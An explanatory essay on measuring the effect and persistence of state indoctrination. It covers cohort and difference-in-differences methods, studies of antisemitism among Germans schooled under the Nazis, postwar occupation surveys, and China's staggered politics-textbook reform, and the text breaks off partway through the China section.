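# How well state indoctrination of loyalty works and how long it lasts

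## What counts as indoctrinated loyalty and how researchers measure it

State indoctrination is a government's organised effort to make people hold the values and beliefs it wants, mainly through schools and the media. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did this on a vast scale, using youth organisations as well as schools, and governments of several kinds do it today. *Russian Schools After 2022* (2025), Russia.Post's summary of a study by anonymous education experts, reports that teachers in Russia have had to teach more and more ideology since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, partly through lessons called "Conversations about Important Things".

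Indoctrination programmes usually aim to instil loyalty, meaning an attachment to a regime, a nation or a leader that disposes a person to support it. Counting the lessons taught measures only the government's effort, not whether the teaching worked. Surveys of former pupils are also hard to interpret, because people who profess loyalty might have been loyal without the lessons, or might think it unwise to answer otherwise. A survey taken while the regime is still in power also can't show whether the loyalty would outlast it. Researchers can partly address these problems, but their methods rest on further assumptions.

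### Defining and scoring indoctrination

A 1901 dictionary defined indoctrination simply as instruction, and the word became associated with propaganda and brainwashing after the First World War. *Varieties of Indoctrination* (Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a way close to the older sense. It defines indoctrination as a deliberate, regime-led process of socialising citizens to support the regime's values, principles and norms, so that they comply voluntarily and stay loyal in a crisis. "Regime" here means the ruling elite of either a democracy or a dictatorship, so lessons in tolerance and voting can count as indoctrination, as can lessons in devotion to the leader.

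Many philosophers of education use a narrower definition, under which only the uncritical implanting of beliefs counts. This rules out much of the evidence about civics teaching in democracies, which the broader definition would treat as evidence on whether indoctrination works.

The broad definition classes teaching as indoctrination by its intent, whether or not it succeeds. Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues (2023) note in *Varieties of Indoctrination (V-Indoc)*, the working-paper version of the same project, that a regime may have the means to indoctrinate and not use them, or may try and fail. The project's dataset, V-Indoc, therefore scores what states do rather than what citizens come to think. It separates a state's capacity to indoctrinate ("indoctrination potential") from the content of the teaching.

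The index measures the potential for indoctrination in education partly by centralisation, meaning whether a national authority sets the curriculum and approves the textbooks. It also measures control over teachers, based on whether they are hired and fired for political reasons, have independent unions and are free to depart from the curriculum. The index counts effort too, such as compulsory political education in primary and secondary school and a dominant ideology in history lessons. Content gets two separate scores. The democratic score rises when the curriculum presents democratic norms, covers political rights, gives more than one interpretation of historical events and leaves pupils room to discuss them. The patriotic score depends on how much language lessons celebrate the nation and schools celebrate symbols such as the flag and the anthem.

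The scores rest on expert judgement. The team approached 24,000 education specialists in 2021, and 760 completed the survey between January and May 2022, rating 160 countries for each year from 1945 to 2021. Most questions used a four-point scale. A statistical model combined the ratings into one estimate per country and year, adjusting for differences in how experts read the scale and how often they made mistakes. To help with this adjustment, the experts also rated hypothetical countries, which showed who marked harshly or leniently. V-Dem, the Swedish-based democracy-measurement project that hosts the data, lists 27 indicators and 13 composite indices on its *Varieties of Indoctrination* page.

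On a scale from 0 to 1, North Korea scored 0.932 for indoctrination potential in 2021 and China 0.866. Norway scored 0.566, above the world average, because a democracy with a strong national curriculum can also deliver a coherent message to every child. The content of the teaching distinguishes these cases. North Korea's democratic score was 0.031 and its patriotic score 0.96. Among dictatorships in 103 countries between 1946 and 2010, Neundorf and colleagues found more potential under dominant parties and personal rulers than under military juntas, and the least under monarchies.

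The scores require some care. The median country-year relies on five experts, but some countries have only one, and requiring at least three reduces coverage from 160 countries to 122. The scores are also not based on observed lessons, and teachers may depart from the official curriculum. A study of pupils' notebooks from 1970s Argentina showed teachers dropping official themes and adding their own, even though the school system was highly centralised. The index also assumes that stricter control makes indoctrination more effective. This is plausible, but an outcome study would have to establish it, so a high score is evidence of a capable and determined state but doesn't show that citizens are loyal.

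### Four outcomes that go by the name of loyalty

Measuring the effects on citizens is harder, partly because researchers study different things but describe their results in similar words. They need to distinguish at least four outcomes.

- **Belief in a doctrine** is agreement with what the regime teaches about the world: that private ownership is exploitation, say, or that a certain minority is dangerous.
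- **Trust in the regime** is confidence in the people and institutions that govern, such as the central government, the courts or the police.
- **Attachment to the nation** is pride in the country and identification with it.
- **Behaviour** is what people do: voting, joining the party, volunteering for the army, informing on a neighbour.

A person can easily be attached to the nation or its official ideology without supporting the government. A convinced socialist may despise the party leadership for betraying socialism, and a patriot may oppose the government for the country's sake. Neundorf and colleagues, following the political scientist David Easton, make a similar distinction between support for the current regime and people's national identity and loyalty to the state. Governments have an interest in blurring this distinction because it lets them call criticism of themselves unpatriotic.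 Blurring it can also mislead researchers, since a patriotic course that raises national pride may not raise support for the government that paid for it.

Even within a single study, the finding can depend on which outcome is measured. *Cohort Effects of Democratization on Diffuse Regime Support and Emancipative Values* (Chavez, 2026) used surveys from countries that had become democratic for the first time to test whether coming of age under democracy has a lasting effect. It found no evidence of an effect on support for the regime, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out one of meaningful size within that design. Birth cohorts did differ in "emancipative values", a measure of how much people prize freedom and equality, but Chavez concluded that the data could not attribute the difference to the formative years. A less careful study that measured only values could have reported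 that democratic upbringing had succeeded.

Of the items in the list, behaviour is the one that rulers have most reason to want and that researchers most rarely manage to observe. It can also demand much more of people than stated agreement does. Fighting for a regime may get a person killed, whereas agreeing with a survey question requires no sacrifice in most settings.

### Immediate effect, persistence and depth

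When researchers measure loyalty matters as much as which outcome they measure. An immediate effect appears during the teaching or soon after it. Persistence is how much of that effect remains after the teaching stops, and especially after the regime has gone. If a course raises trust by 20 percentage points at graduation, and trust is still 5 points higher among former pupils two decades later, a quarter of the effect has persisted. A researcher with only the later survey cannot tell whether a strong effect faded or a weak one lasted. Few studies have both measurements. One exception is Elsayed, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), who combined a survey fielded right before reunification with contemporary ones to study East Germany.

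The main theoretical reason to expect indoctrinated loyalty to last is the impressionable years hypothesis, which holds that people are very open to attitude change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and that this openness then drops steeply and stays low for the rest of life. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Krosnick and Alwin tested it against the increasing persistence hypothesis, which holds that people gradually become more resistant to change throughout their lives. They used American election studies from the 1950s to 1980 that interviewed the same people repeatedly, and modelled how stable attitudes were at each age after allowing for error in the answers. The results favoured the impressionable years hypothesis.

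Two things limit how far this applies to indoctrination. The sensitive period in the hypothesis begins in late adolescence, but indoctrinating states direct much of their effort at younger children. The Americans in those studies also lived under one constitution throughout, so the stability of their attitudes is only indirect evidence of whether attitudes last when the regime collapses, the textbooks change and old heroes are treated as criminals.

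An attitude is deep to the extent that the person sincerely holds it, acts on it even at some personal loss and keeps it despite contrary evidence. Neundorf and colleagues describe the ultimate aim of indoctrination as a commitment that survives shocks such as poor regime performance. An attitude can persist without being deep. For example, a man may repeat at seventy what he learned at twelve because nothing ever gave him a reason to reconsider it.

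Sincerity is the hardest part to check because of preference falsification, which means expressing a political view in public that one does not hold in private. Fear is one cause. Schooling may be another, since pupils learn partly which beliefs to display in public and how. A course that taught only this would still produce more loyal survey answers, which might be enough for some rulers. Researchers who let people answer without exposing themselves have found much concealed opinion in some autocracies and little in others. Preference falsification also makes it hard to measure how long loyalty lasts. When professed loyalty drops after a regime falls, people may have changed their minds, stopped pretending to be loyal, or started pretending to hold the newly favored views.

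### Age, survey year and birth year

The simplest way to look for a lasting effect is to compare birth cohorts: people born in one span of years, who went to school under the regime, against people born earlier or later, who did not. The data are often easy to come by, because general opinion surveys record age. The trouble is that a cohort difference has three possible sources. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, distinguish age effects, which are changes over the course of people's lives; period effects, which come from the events of particular years; and cohort effects, which arise as people with different characteristics replace older ones. The three are tied together by an identity:

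age = survey year − birth year

Anyone who knows two of these numbers knows the third, so it is impossible to vary one while holding the other two fixed.

In a hypothetical country, a regime that taught children to revere a strong leader fell in 1950. In 1980 a pollster asks whether the country needs such a leader. Among people born in 1930, who did all their schooling under the regime, 40 per cent say yes, compared with 20 per cent of people born in 1955. The regime's schools may have added those 20 points. But the older group is also 25 years older, and if support for strong leaders rises by 0.8 points a year as people age, ageing alone would produce the same gap. The pollster therefore repeats the survey in 2005, when the younger group is 50, the same age as the older group was in 1980.

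| Explanation | Born 1930: agreement in 1980 and 2005 | Born 1955: agreement in 1980 and 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| The old schools added 20 points; nothing else matters | 40%, then 40% | 20%, then 20% |
| Ageing adds 0.8 points a year | 40%, then 60% | 20%, then 40% |
| Ageing adds 0.8 points a year, while events lower everyone's agreement by 0.8 points a year | 40%, then 40% | 20%, then 20% |

If the pollster finds 40 and 20 per cent again, ageing alone cannot explain the gap. The explanation could still be either schooling or ageing combined with a national drift in the opposite direction, and further surveys of these two groups would not distinguish between them as long as the drift continued. Following the same individuals for decades does not solve the problem if they all belong to one cohort, because they all age over the same years, and the effects of ageing cannot be separated from those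 of events.

Fosse and Winship describe two partial solutions. The first is to limit the effect of ageing to a plausible range. If ageing could plausibly add no more than 0.2 points a year, it accounts for at most 5 of the 20 points in the 1980 survey, which leaves at least 15 for the difference between cohorts. The second relies on the fact that the identity hides only straight-line trends, so researchers can still recover bends and jumps from surveys taken in several years. For example, if agreement drops suddenly between people born in 1939 and people born in 1941, the drop appears at about age 40 in 1980 and at about age 65 in 2005. A drop that stays at the same birth years is hard to attribute to ageing. Cohort surveys in Germany show a pattern of this type, with more antisemitism among people who grew up under the Nazis than among those born before or after.

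Even when researchers establish a cohort effect, schooling may not be the cause. Children who went to school under a dictatorship may also have shared other experiences, such as war, hunger, the loss of a father or a particular kind of family discipline.

### Comparing pupils of the same age

A better comparison is between people who were the same age in the same year but were taught different lessons. School reforms sometimes make this possible, when a new curriculum reaches some regions before others. The standard method is difference in differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a new policy with the change over the same period in a group that was not.

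Researchers can estimate a textbook's effect by comparing regions that adopt it at different times. In a hypothetical example, northern provinces adopt a new politics textbook in 2007 and southern ones in 2010. Of the pupils who entered high school in 2006, half in each region end up trusting the government. Of those who entered in 2008, 65 per cent do in the north and 55 per cent in the south, where pupils still used the old book. Trust rose by 15 points in the north and by 5 in the south, so the new book's estimated effect is 10 points. Subtracting one change from the other removes the influence of national events and pupils' ages, which affected both regions alike. China staggered a reform in this way. According to Neundorf and colleagues' summary, it raised trust in officials and brought students' views of democracy closer to the official one.

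The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new book, northern trust would also have risen by 5 points. Researchers can check whether trust in the two regions moved together beforehand, but not what would have happened in the north afterwards without the book. Trends may also be parallel on one scale but not on another, a problem Jun and Lee (2024) discuss in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*. Suppose trust rises from 50 to 60 per cent in the south and from 80 to 90 per cent in the north. In percentage points, both rose by 10, so the textbook's estimated effect is zero. In odds, the south went from 1:1 to 3:2, and the same proportional rise would have brought the north only to about 86 per cent, so the textbook's estimated effect is about 4 points. Statistics alone can't determine which scale is correct, and Jun and Lee in effect advise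 reporting both.

Both textbooks in the invented case came from the state, so the 10 points are the effect of replacing one official message with another. That effect could be far smaller than the effect of twelve years of official messages compared with none.

### The persuasion rate

Ten points may be a lot or a little, depending on how many people there were to win over. The persuasion rate, which the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007 in a study of Fox News and voting, corrects for this. In its simplest form:

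persuasion rate = effect ÷ share who would not have held the view without exposure

If 60 per cent of pupils would trust the government under the old textbook and 70 per cent do under the new one, the effect is 10 percentage points. The share left to persuade is 40 per cent, so the persuasion rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. In a school where the new textbook raises trust from 90 to 95 per cent, the effect is only 5 points, but the persuasion rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50 per cent, because the book persuaded half of the pupils who would not otherwise have trusted the government.

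Jun and Lee also calculate how much of the trust observed after a message is due to that message. After the new textbook, 70 per cent trust the government, and 10 of those 70 percentage points are due to the book, so it accounts for a seventh of the trust. This second figure may be more useful for judging a regime's hold on its people, because a message can work very well on the few who doubted and still explain little of the loyalty observed.

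When only some of the target group receives the message, as with a broadcast that not everyone hears, researchers usually also divide the effect by the difference in exposure. If a broadcast reaches half of one region and none of another, and trust is 10 points higher in the first, the persuasion rate rises from 25 per cent to 50. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, showed that the result need not equal the persuasion rate of any actual population, because the people who tune in may differ from those who don't. It can even exceed 100 per cent. If the broadcast reached only a fifth of the first region and the other figures stayed the same, the formula would give 125 per cent.

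The simple formula also assumes that the message drives nobody away. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) lists distrust, annoyance and a feeling of coercion as reasons why people might move in the opposite direction, and a compulsory course in loyalty could well provoke all three. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 pupils would have trusted the government anyway. If the new textbook wins over 15 of the doubters and alienates 5 of the believers, the total still rises to 70 and the formula still gives 25 per cent, though the book persuaded 15 of the 40 doubters, or 37.5 per cent. So where backlash is possible, the calculated rate is a minimum. If the book alienates more pupils than it wins over, the minimum is zero, and researchers cannot tell from the average alone whether the course persuaded nobody or persuaded some pupils while turning more against the regime.

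## Birth-cohort surveys of Germans who grew up under the Nazis

The Nazis governed Germany only from 1933 to 1945, so in the 1990s researchers could still compare many Germans who had grown up before, during and after Nazi rule. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used surveys from more than half a century after the regime fell to test whether Germans who had been taught by the Nazis as children still thought worse of Jews than other Germans did.

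Those children had encountered antisemitism in every part of their education. *Taught to hate* (2015), the same economists' summary for general readers, reproduces a mathematics exercise in which pupils read that the Reich had 66,060,000 inhabitants, of whom 499,682 were Jews, and had to calculate what percentage were "aliens". The regime banned rival youth organisations in 1933 and by 1936 had made its own compulsory from age ten for children it classed as Aryan. In the official handbook for teaching the Hitler Youth, 45 of the 105 pages were about race.

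### The gap between cohorts

The German General Social Survey (ALLBUS) asked representative samples seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006. Four covered equal rights for Jews, shame about German crimes against them, having a Jewish neighbour and having a Jew marry into the family. The other three asked whether Jews had too much influence in the world, were partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploited their status as victims for gain. Answers ran from 1 to 7, and Voigtländer and Voth recoded them so that 7 was always the most hostile. They excluded people with foreign parents or grandparents, which left about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities.

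The first measure of antisemitism is the average of all seven answers, and a quarter of Germans scored 4 or more on it. The second is the share of "committed anti-Semites", people who answered 6 or 7 to every question about influence, responsibility and exploitation. Only about 4 per cent of respondents met this strict test.

Among people born in the 1930s, about 10 per cent did. That was more than double the share among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s, and almost three times the share among those born after 1950. Voigtländer and Voth then adjusted for sex, education, views of the economy, town size and a few other characteristics:

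| Comparison | Committed antisemites | Average score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1930–39, against everyone else | +5.8 percentage points | +0.35 |
| Born 1930–39, against others born before 1950 | +3.9 percentage points | +0.20 |
| Born 1920–39, against everyone else | +4.4 percentage points | +0.37 |

In the 1930s cohort, 9.4 per cent of people were committed antisemites, compared with 3.6 per cent of everyone else. The cohort's average score was 0.35 higher than the mean of 3.15 for everyone else, a difference of about 0.3 of a standard deviation. Both gaps shrink considerably when the comparison leaves out people born since 1950. Younger Germans are generally less antisemitic, for reasons that may have little to do with the Nazis, and including them inflates both gaps.

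If indoctrination caused the whole 5.8 points, its persuasion rate was about 6 per cent (5.8 ÷ 96.4), counting as persuaded only people who still held extreme views decades later. Even at that low rate, indoctrination would account for about three-fifths of the committed antisemites in that cohort.

The 1930s cohort made up about 17 per cent of the sample, or roughly 750 people, so the 10 per cent represents only about 75 people. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 8 percentage points. But so few people provide only weak evidence for finer comparisons, such as those between towns.

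### The missing extremists among men born in the 1920s

Germans born in the 1920s spent longer in Nazi schools and youth groups than those born in the 1930s, so they should show at least as large an effect. Their average scores do show this, for both men and women. The share of committed antisemites is also unusually high among women born in the 1920s, but not among men.

Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to the war. Many fanatical young Nazis volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the SS's military branch, which had especially high casualties. The most extreme men of that generation may therefore have died long before 1996. As evidence, the economists show that fewer men born in the 1920s survived to enter the sample in places with a record of antisemitic activity, such as attacks on synagogues, deportations and letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*.

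The explanation fits the result for women, but it requires committed antisemites to have died at a much higher rate than other men. If 9.4 per cent of men born in the 1920s had become committed antisemites, as in the next cohort, and war deaths alone cut this to 3.6 per cent, they would have survived at little more than a third of the rate of other men. For example, if 70 per cent of other men survived, only about 25 per cent of the committed antisemites did. War deaths probably explain some of the missing effect, but military defeat or captivity may also have changed the minds of some survivors.

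The measures of local antisemitic activity come from an earlier article by Voigtländer and Voth, which traced violence against Jews in the 1920s and 1930s back to medieval pogroms. Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) criticise that article, but their criticism is more relevant to the evidence about war deaths than to the cohort gap. Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis of the gap.

### Where indoctrination added most

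In the decades before the First World War, several German parties campaigned on little besides hostility to Jews. They never won a large share of the national vote, but they took more than 40 per cent in some districts. Voigtländer and Voth used these parties' average vote share in the six elections from 1890 to 1912 to measure how antisemitic each place was before the Nazis existed. They then tested whether the gap between the 1930s cohort and everyone else was wider where that share was higher.

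It was. With their full set of controls, the estimate for committed antisemites works out as:

extra percentage points among people born in the 1930s = 4.3 + 0.4 × antisemitic vote share (in per cent)

Being born in the 1930s goes with an extra 4.3 points in a town where these parties won nothing, 8.3 points where they averaged 10 per cent, and 12.3 points where they averaged 20 per cent. For people born in other decades, a 10 per cent vote adds only about 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The local tradition of antisemitism therefore shows up mainly in people who were children under the Nazis.

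The size of this amplification is uncertain because there are only about 75 extremists, spread over 264 towns. An antisemitic vote of 10 per cent could plausibly add anything from 1 to 7 points to the gap. The average score gives firmer evidence of the amplification because it uses everyone's answers. On that measure, the gap is about 0.29 points in a town with no antisemitic vote and 0.49 points in a town with 10 per cent.

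The teaching appears to have worked even in towns with no antisemitic vote, where the increase of 4.3 points would more than double the usual share of committed antisemites. Some of these towns may have been more prejudiced than their vote suggests, because the calculation also counts a town as zero if no antisemitic candidate ever stood there. Leaving out towns with no such candidate gives very similar results.

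Other local influences seem to have weakened the effect of the teaching. In their earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found that growing up under the Nazis had a much smaller effect in areas with substantial support for left-wing parties. Children there were more likely to have parents or neighbours who disagreed with what the school taught. Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that children like him "never had a chance" unless their parents had the courage to pass on their opposition, and that few parents did.

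Voigtländer and Voth attribute the amplification to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits existing beliefs. Alternatively, children in antisemitic towns may have received more indoctrination. Their teachers and youth leaders were often local people, and may have taught the racial material with more enthusiasm. It isn't possible to tell from the survey whether the pupils were more receptive or their teachers more zealous.

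It also records where respondents lived in 1996 or 2006, which is not always where they grew up, and millions of Germans moved after the war. Random moves would blur the pattern and make amplification look weaker than it was. The working paper found such blurring, with local antisemitism persisting less in places that took in many ethnic Germans expelled from eastern Europe.

The 2015 article also reports an "echo effect". Towns with an unusually high share of extremists in the 1930s cohort also have more antisemitism among people born after 1945, and even among those born after 1975. The correlation remains after allowing for the vote before 1914. Parents may have passed on what the Nazis taught them, but any unmeasured local influence that affected all generations would produce the same correlation.

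### Why the credit goes to schools

The Nazis reached children through several channels, and the cohort gap alone can't show which of them mattered. Voigtländer and Voth compared towns by their radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi Party members per head, and checked whether the 1930s cohort was more antisemitic where these were more common. None of the three predicted extra antisemitism in that cohort, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. The economists concluded that schools and youth organisations accounted for most of the indoctrination's effect.

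Every German child had to attend school and, from 1936, every "Aryan" child had to join the youth organisations, so there were no children who had escaped this teaching to compare with. The study also has no case in which schooling changed while other things stayed the same. It argues by elimination, showing that local differences in media and party strength mattered little and attributing the effect to what all children had in common. But children everywhere also lived with the regime's laws against Jews and its newspapers, and saw Jewish neighbours losing their jobs, homes and legal protection. Any of these could have led them to believe that Jews were inferior or dangerous.

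Radio subscriptions are also a crude measure of what a child heard. A null result from surveying these children later in life is weak evidence about how radio affected adults at the time. Researchers have studied that effect separately for the years before and after 1933.

### Ageing, war and the years after 1945

Ageing is a poor explanation for this gap. The share of committed antisemites peaks among people born in the 1930s, who were between 57 and 76 when they took part in ALLBUS. If people grew more hostile to Jews as they aged, the share would have been highest among the oldest respondents.

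Older evidence makes ageing an even less plausible explanation. *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) summarises nearly 200 reports on opinion surveys that the American military government ran between 1945 and 1949. One survey, from April 1948, found more antisemitism among Germans aged 15 to 19 than in any other age group. These teenagers were born between 1928 and 1933, so most of them belonged to the cohort that stood out again in 1996 and 2006. Ageing could explain both results only if it made people unusually antisemitic in their teens and again around retirement.

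A wartime childhood is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many Germans born in the 1930s lived through bombing, flight, hunger and the loss of a father, which might have left them bitter whatever their teachers said. But hardship alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. Children born in the early 1940s suffered much of it too, yet the share of committed antisemites in the 1940s cohort is less than half that in the 1930s cohort. It is also unclear why hunger or bombing would have produced more hatred of Jews in towns that had voted for antisemitic parties half a century earlier, unless people in distress fell back on old local prejudices. ALLBUS asked some of the same questions about Turks and other foreigners as about Jews, so comparing the 1930s cohort's answers would help, since general bitterness should show up in both.

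A more serious difficulty is that roughly half of the 1930s cohort had not turned ten, the age for joining the youth organisations, when the war ended. Those born in 1939 were about six and had barely started school. Voigtländer and Voth reply that preschool children in several countries already favour their own group and dislike others, and they cite Heck's recollection of absorbing nationalist teaching at five and six. This makes an early effect possible. Results for single birth years would be a better test, because if schooling was the cause, people born in 1930 should be more antisemitic than people born in 1939. The article's main results group people by decade, which hides any such difference.

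The gap also does not fit the impressionable years hypothesis, under which late adolescence and early adulthood matter most. A German born in 1915 spent those years under Nazi rule, while one born in 1935 spent them in the 1950s. The older person should therefore be more prejudiced, but the survey shows the opposite. Perhaps ethnic prejudice forms earlier than other political attitudes, or something that happened to the younger group after 1945 contributed.

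Resentment of the occupiers may explain some of the antisemitism among Germans who were teenagers in the late 1940s. Voigtländer and Voth's working paper reports more antisemitism today in the former American and French zones than in the British and Soviet ones, even after allowing for how each area voted before 1933. It attributes the difference partly to the American denazification programme, which removed and punished Nazi supporters. The programme affected a quarter of the zone's population, and many Germans thought it was unfair. However, four zones are too few to rule out other regional differences as the cause.

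Generations may also differ in how honestly they answer surveys. Antisemitism became a public taboo after 1945, and Germans who went to school later may have learned better than their elders to hide such views from interviewers. People who grew up under the Nazis would then appear more antisemitic than younger Germans even if their private beliefs were the same. This can't easily explain why they also appear more antisemitic than people born before 1920, who also went to school before the taboo.

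The most defensible reading is that growing up under the Nazis made people lastingly more antisemitic, and that the study can't show how much of this was due to the schools.

### Attachment to Nazism and Hitler after the war

The seven ALLBUS questions measure hostility to a minority, which the regime taught as doctrine, rather than loyalty. A person could hold all these prejudices and still despise Hitler for losing the war. Respondents also only had to answer questions, whereas the soldiers who kept fighting in 1945 had to act, whatever their reasons. The occupation surveys are more useful evidence of attachment to the regime itself.

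Postwar surveys of Germans show little remaining loyalty to Hitler. In the American zone, only 12 per cent recalled trusting him as leader until the end of the war, while 35 per cent claimed never to have trusted him and 16 per cent to have lost faith by the time war broke out in 1939. In October 1946, 72 per cent would have liked to see him on trial at Nuremberg. After reviewing all the surveys, Merritt and Merritt guessed that 15 to 18 per cent of adults were "unreconstructed Nazis", a figure they call impressionistic. A trend report in *OMGUS-Umfragen*, from German History in Documents and Images, puts the share hoping for a new strong Führer or a revival of the old national spirit at 10 to 15 per cent.

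Many Germans still approved of Nazism as an idea after the war. Interviewers asked whether National Socialism had been a bad idea, or a good idea badly carried out. According to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)*, 53 per cent chose "a good idea" in November 1945, 42 per cent in July 1946 and 55 per cent in August 1947. Among people under 30, who had spent much of their youth under the regime, 68 per cent chose it in August 1947. This is consistent with an effect of indoctrination, but it could also reflect being young in 1947.

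The question also leaves unclear which idea people thought was good. In July 1947, those who defended National Socialism preferred economic security to liberty by 70 per cent to 22, so some may have had jobs and order in mind more than race or conquest. Events also affected people's answers. When asked to choose between living under Nazism and living under communism, 19 per cent picked Nazism in November 1945, and more than twice that share did in February 1949, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Nazi schooling had ended before the first of these surveys, so it cannot have caused the rise.

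A survey of 1,470 people in the zone, reported in August 1946, found that 33 per cent thought Jews should not have the same rights as "Aryans". Another 10 per cent or so would condemn a German who married a "non-Aryan". In the same survey, 37 per cent refused to agree that exterminating Jews and Poles "was not necessary for the security of Germans", but this figure deserves little weight because the double negative probably confused many of them.

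Germans had good reason to hide Nazi sympathies from the occupiers, who were dismissing party members from their jobs. In one experiment, the surveyors asked half of a sample whether, before the war, they had agreed with the common view that areas such as the Sudetenland, with its large German minority, should join Germany. They asked the other half the same question but attributed the view to Hitler. Agreement was 36 per cent without his name and 39 per cent with it, and two further pairs of questions, on Jews and on the "Nordic race", showed no significant difference either. Attributing the views to Hitler evidently didn't frighten people into denying them. Merritt and Merritt take the result to suggest that Hitler had tapped and reinforced beliefs that Germans already held.

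Admiration for Hitler and antisemitism both lingered in West Germany. Voigtländer and Voth cite polls from the 1950s in which a quarter of respondents held Hitler in high regard and more than a third felt that Germany should have no Jews living in it. Surveys into the 1970s still classed about a third of the population as antisemitic. By 1989, 14 per cent of people in one survey had extreme or significantly negative views. Some of this antisemitism may have had nothing to do with Nazi rule, since comparative studies in the 1960s suggested that it was about as common in England and France. East Germans, whose parents and grandparents had been through the same Nazi schools, were less antisemitic than West Germans when pollsters could question them after 1989.

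Germans who grew up under the Nazis have remained more antisemitic than other cohorts, though nobody knows how large the difference was in 1945. "The striking thing is that it doesn't go away afterward," Voth told the Associated Press, as The Forward's *Germans Who Grew Up in Nazi Era More Anti-Semitic* reported. Antisemitism in the country as a whole has fallen considerably. Opposition to equal rights for Jews was 33 per cent in the American zone in 1946 and 21.5 per cent across Germany in the ALLBUS surveys, although the wording and the territory differ.

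### Kershaw's sceptical account

Many historians doubt that Nazi propaganda changed minds on a large scale. Ian Kershaw argued in "How effective was Nazi propaganda?" (a chapter in Welch, Kettenacker and colleagues, 1983) that propaganda succeeded mainly where it could build on values and prejudices Germans already had, and did poorly where it contradicted their everyday experience or attacked strong existing loyalties, such as those to the churches. According to a review on the history site PHDN, the historian David Welch thinks propaganda against Jews produced apathy and indifference more than hatred, although it helped reduce opposition to the regime. He also thinks most boys were enchanted with the Hitler Youth, according to the review.

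Nazi teaching had its largest effect where antisemitic parties had once done well, which supports the first half of Kershaw's argument. The effect in towns with no such history is harder to reconcile with it. Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different people. Kershaw's research on popular opinion draws heavily on confidential reports on the public mood, written by Nazi officials and by informants of the exiled Social Democrats. These mostly describe adults who had formed their views before 1933, whereas Voigtländer and Voth study people who had no earlier views to give up. Their results are also consistent with widespread indifference, because about nine in ten of the Germans born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites.

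Kershaw's wider work on the "Hitler myth" helps explain why loyalty to Hitler faded faster than prejudice. Kershaw attributes Hitler's popularity largely to apparent successes, first in the economy and foreign policy and then in war, and shows that it declined as defeats mounted. Losing the war gave Germans an obvious reason to abandon Hitler but no comparable reason to change their opinion of Jews. The occupiers tried to give them one, including by making them attend films about the concentration camps, but could not force them to watch.

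## A staggered textbook reform in China

A textbook reform in China allows a cleaner comparison than surveys of Germans who grew up under the Nazis, which can't isolate the effect of schooling. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese high schools replaced their politics textbooks province by province, so students of the same age under the same government read different books depending on where they lived. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared the political views of nearly 2,000 of these students once they had reached university. The reform changed what students read at school, whereas China's compulsory schooling law affected how long children stayed there.

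### What the new textbooks taught

The reform covered the three years of senior high school. In a 2001 document preparing for it, the Ministry of Education wrote that schooling should give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". In 2004, the State Council, China's highest administrative body, issued a memo on the ideological education of young people. The memo guided the new politics textbooks. Tian Xinming, who chaired the committee that wrote them, called the work "an act at the state level" and expected it to influence a whole generation.

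Cantoni and colleagues used these documents and the textbooks to identify five sets of attitudes that the government wanted to change: those about how officials govern, China's political institutions, its economic system, a national identity shared by the Han majority and ethnic minorities, and the environment. Students now read that a government's authority depends on the rule of law. They learned to distinguish "orderly" political participation, under the leadership of the Communist Party, from "disorderly" participation without it. They also read that state-owned companies are the backbone of the economy and that markets left to themselves cause waste and widen income gaps.

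In the new textbooks, "election" appeared 120 times, up from 2, and "democracy" 282 times, up from 11, while "market economy" fell from 208 to 67. The term for the Chinese nation as an ethnic group went from 1 to 100, partly because the new set included a book on culture. "Environmental protection" and "sustainable development", both absent from the old textbooks, appeared only seven times in total.

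Every province except Shanghai used the same textbooks before the reform and the same new ones after it. Students had good reason to learn the material because they all took an exam on it for university admission. Each exam followed either the old curriculum or the new one, so no student had to study a mixture.

### Comparing students a year apart

Beijing introduced the new books for students who entered high school in 2007, and Hubei for those who entered in 2009. Suppose that researchers later ask students from both places how far they trust their local government, on a scale from 1 to 5, and get these invented averages:

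| | Entered in 2006 | Entered in 2007 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 3.0 (old book) | 3.3 (new book) | +0.3 |
| Hubei | 3.2 (old book) | 3.3 (old book) | +0.1 |

The 2007 entrants average 3.3 in both places, but Beijing's students were less trusting to begin with. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect is Beijing's change of 0.3 minus Hubei's change of 0.1, or 0.2.

Cantoni and colleagues made this comparison across all provinces and cohorts at once, using a regression:

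y_icp = γ_c + δ_p + β × NewCurriculum_cp + ε_icp

Here y is student i's answer, c is the year the student entered high school, and p is the province. The term γ is the part of the answer shared by everyone who entered in the same year, δ is the part shared by everyone from the same province, and ε is everything else about the student. NewCurriculum equals 1 if that year's entrants in that province used the new books and 0 if they used the old ones, so β is the effect of the new books. In the example, δ is 3.0 for Beijing and 3.2 for Hubei, γ is 0 for 2006 and 0.1 for 2007, and β is 0.2. For Beijing's 2007 entrants, this gives 3.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 3.3.

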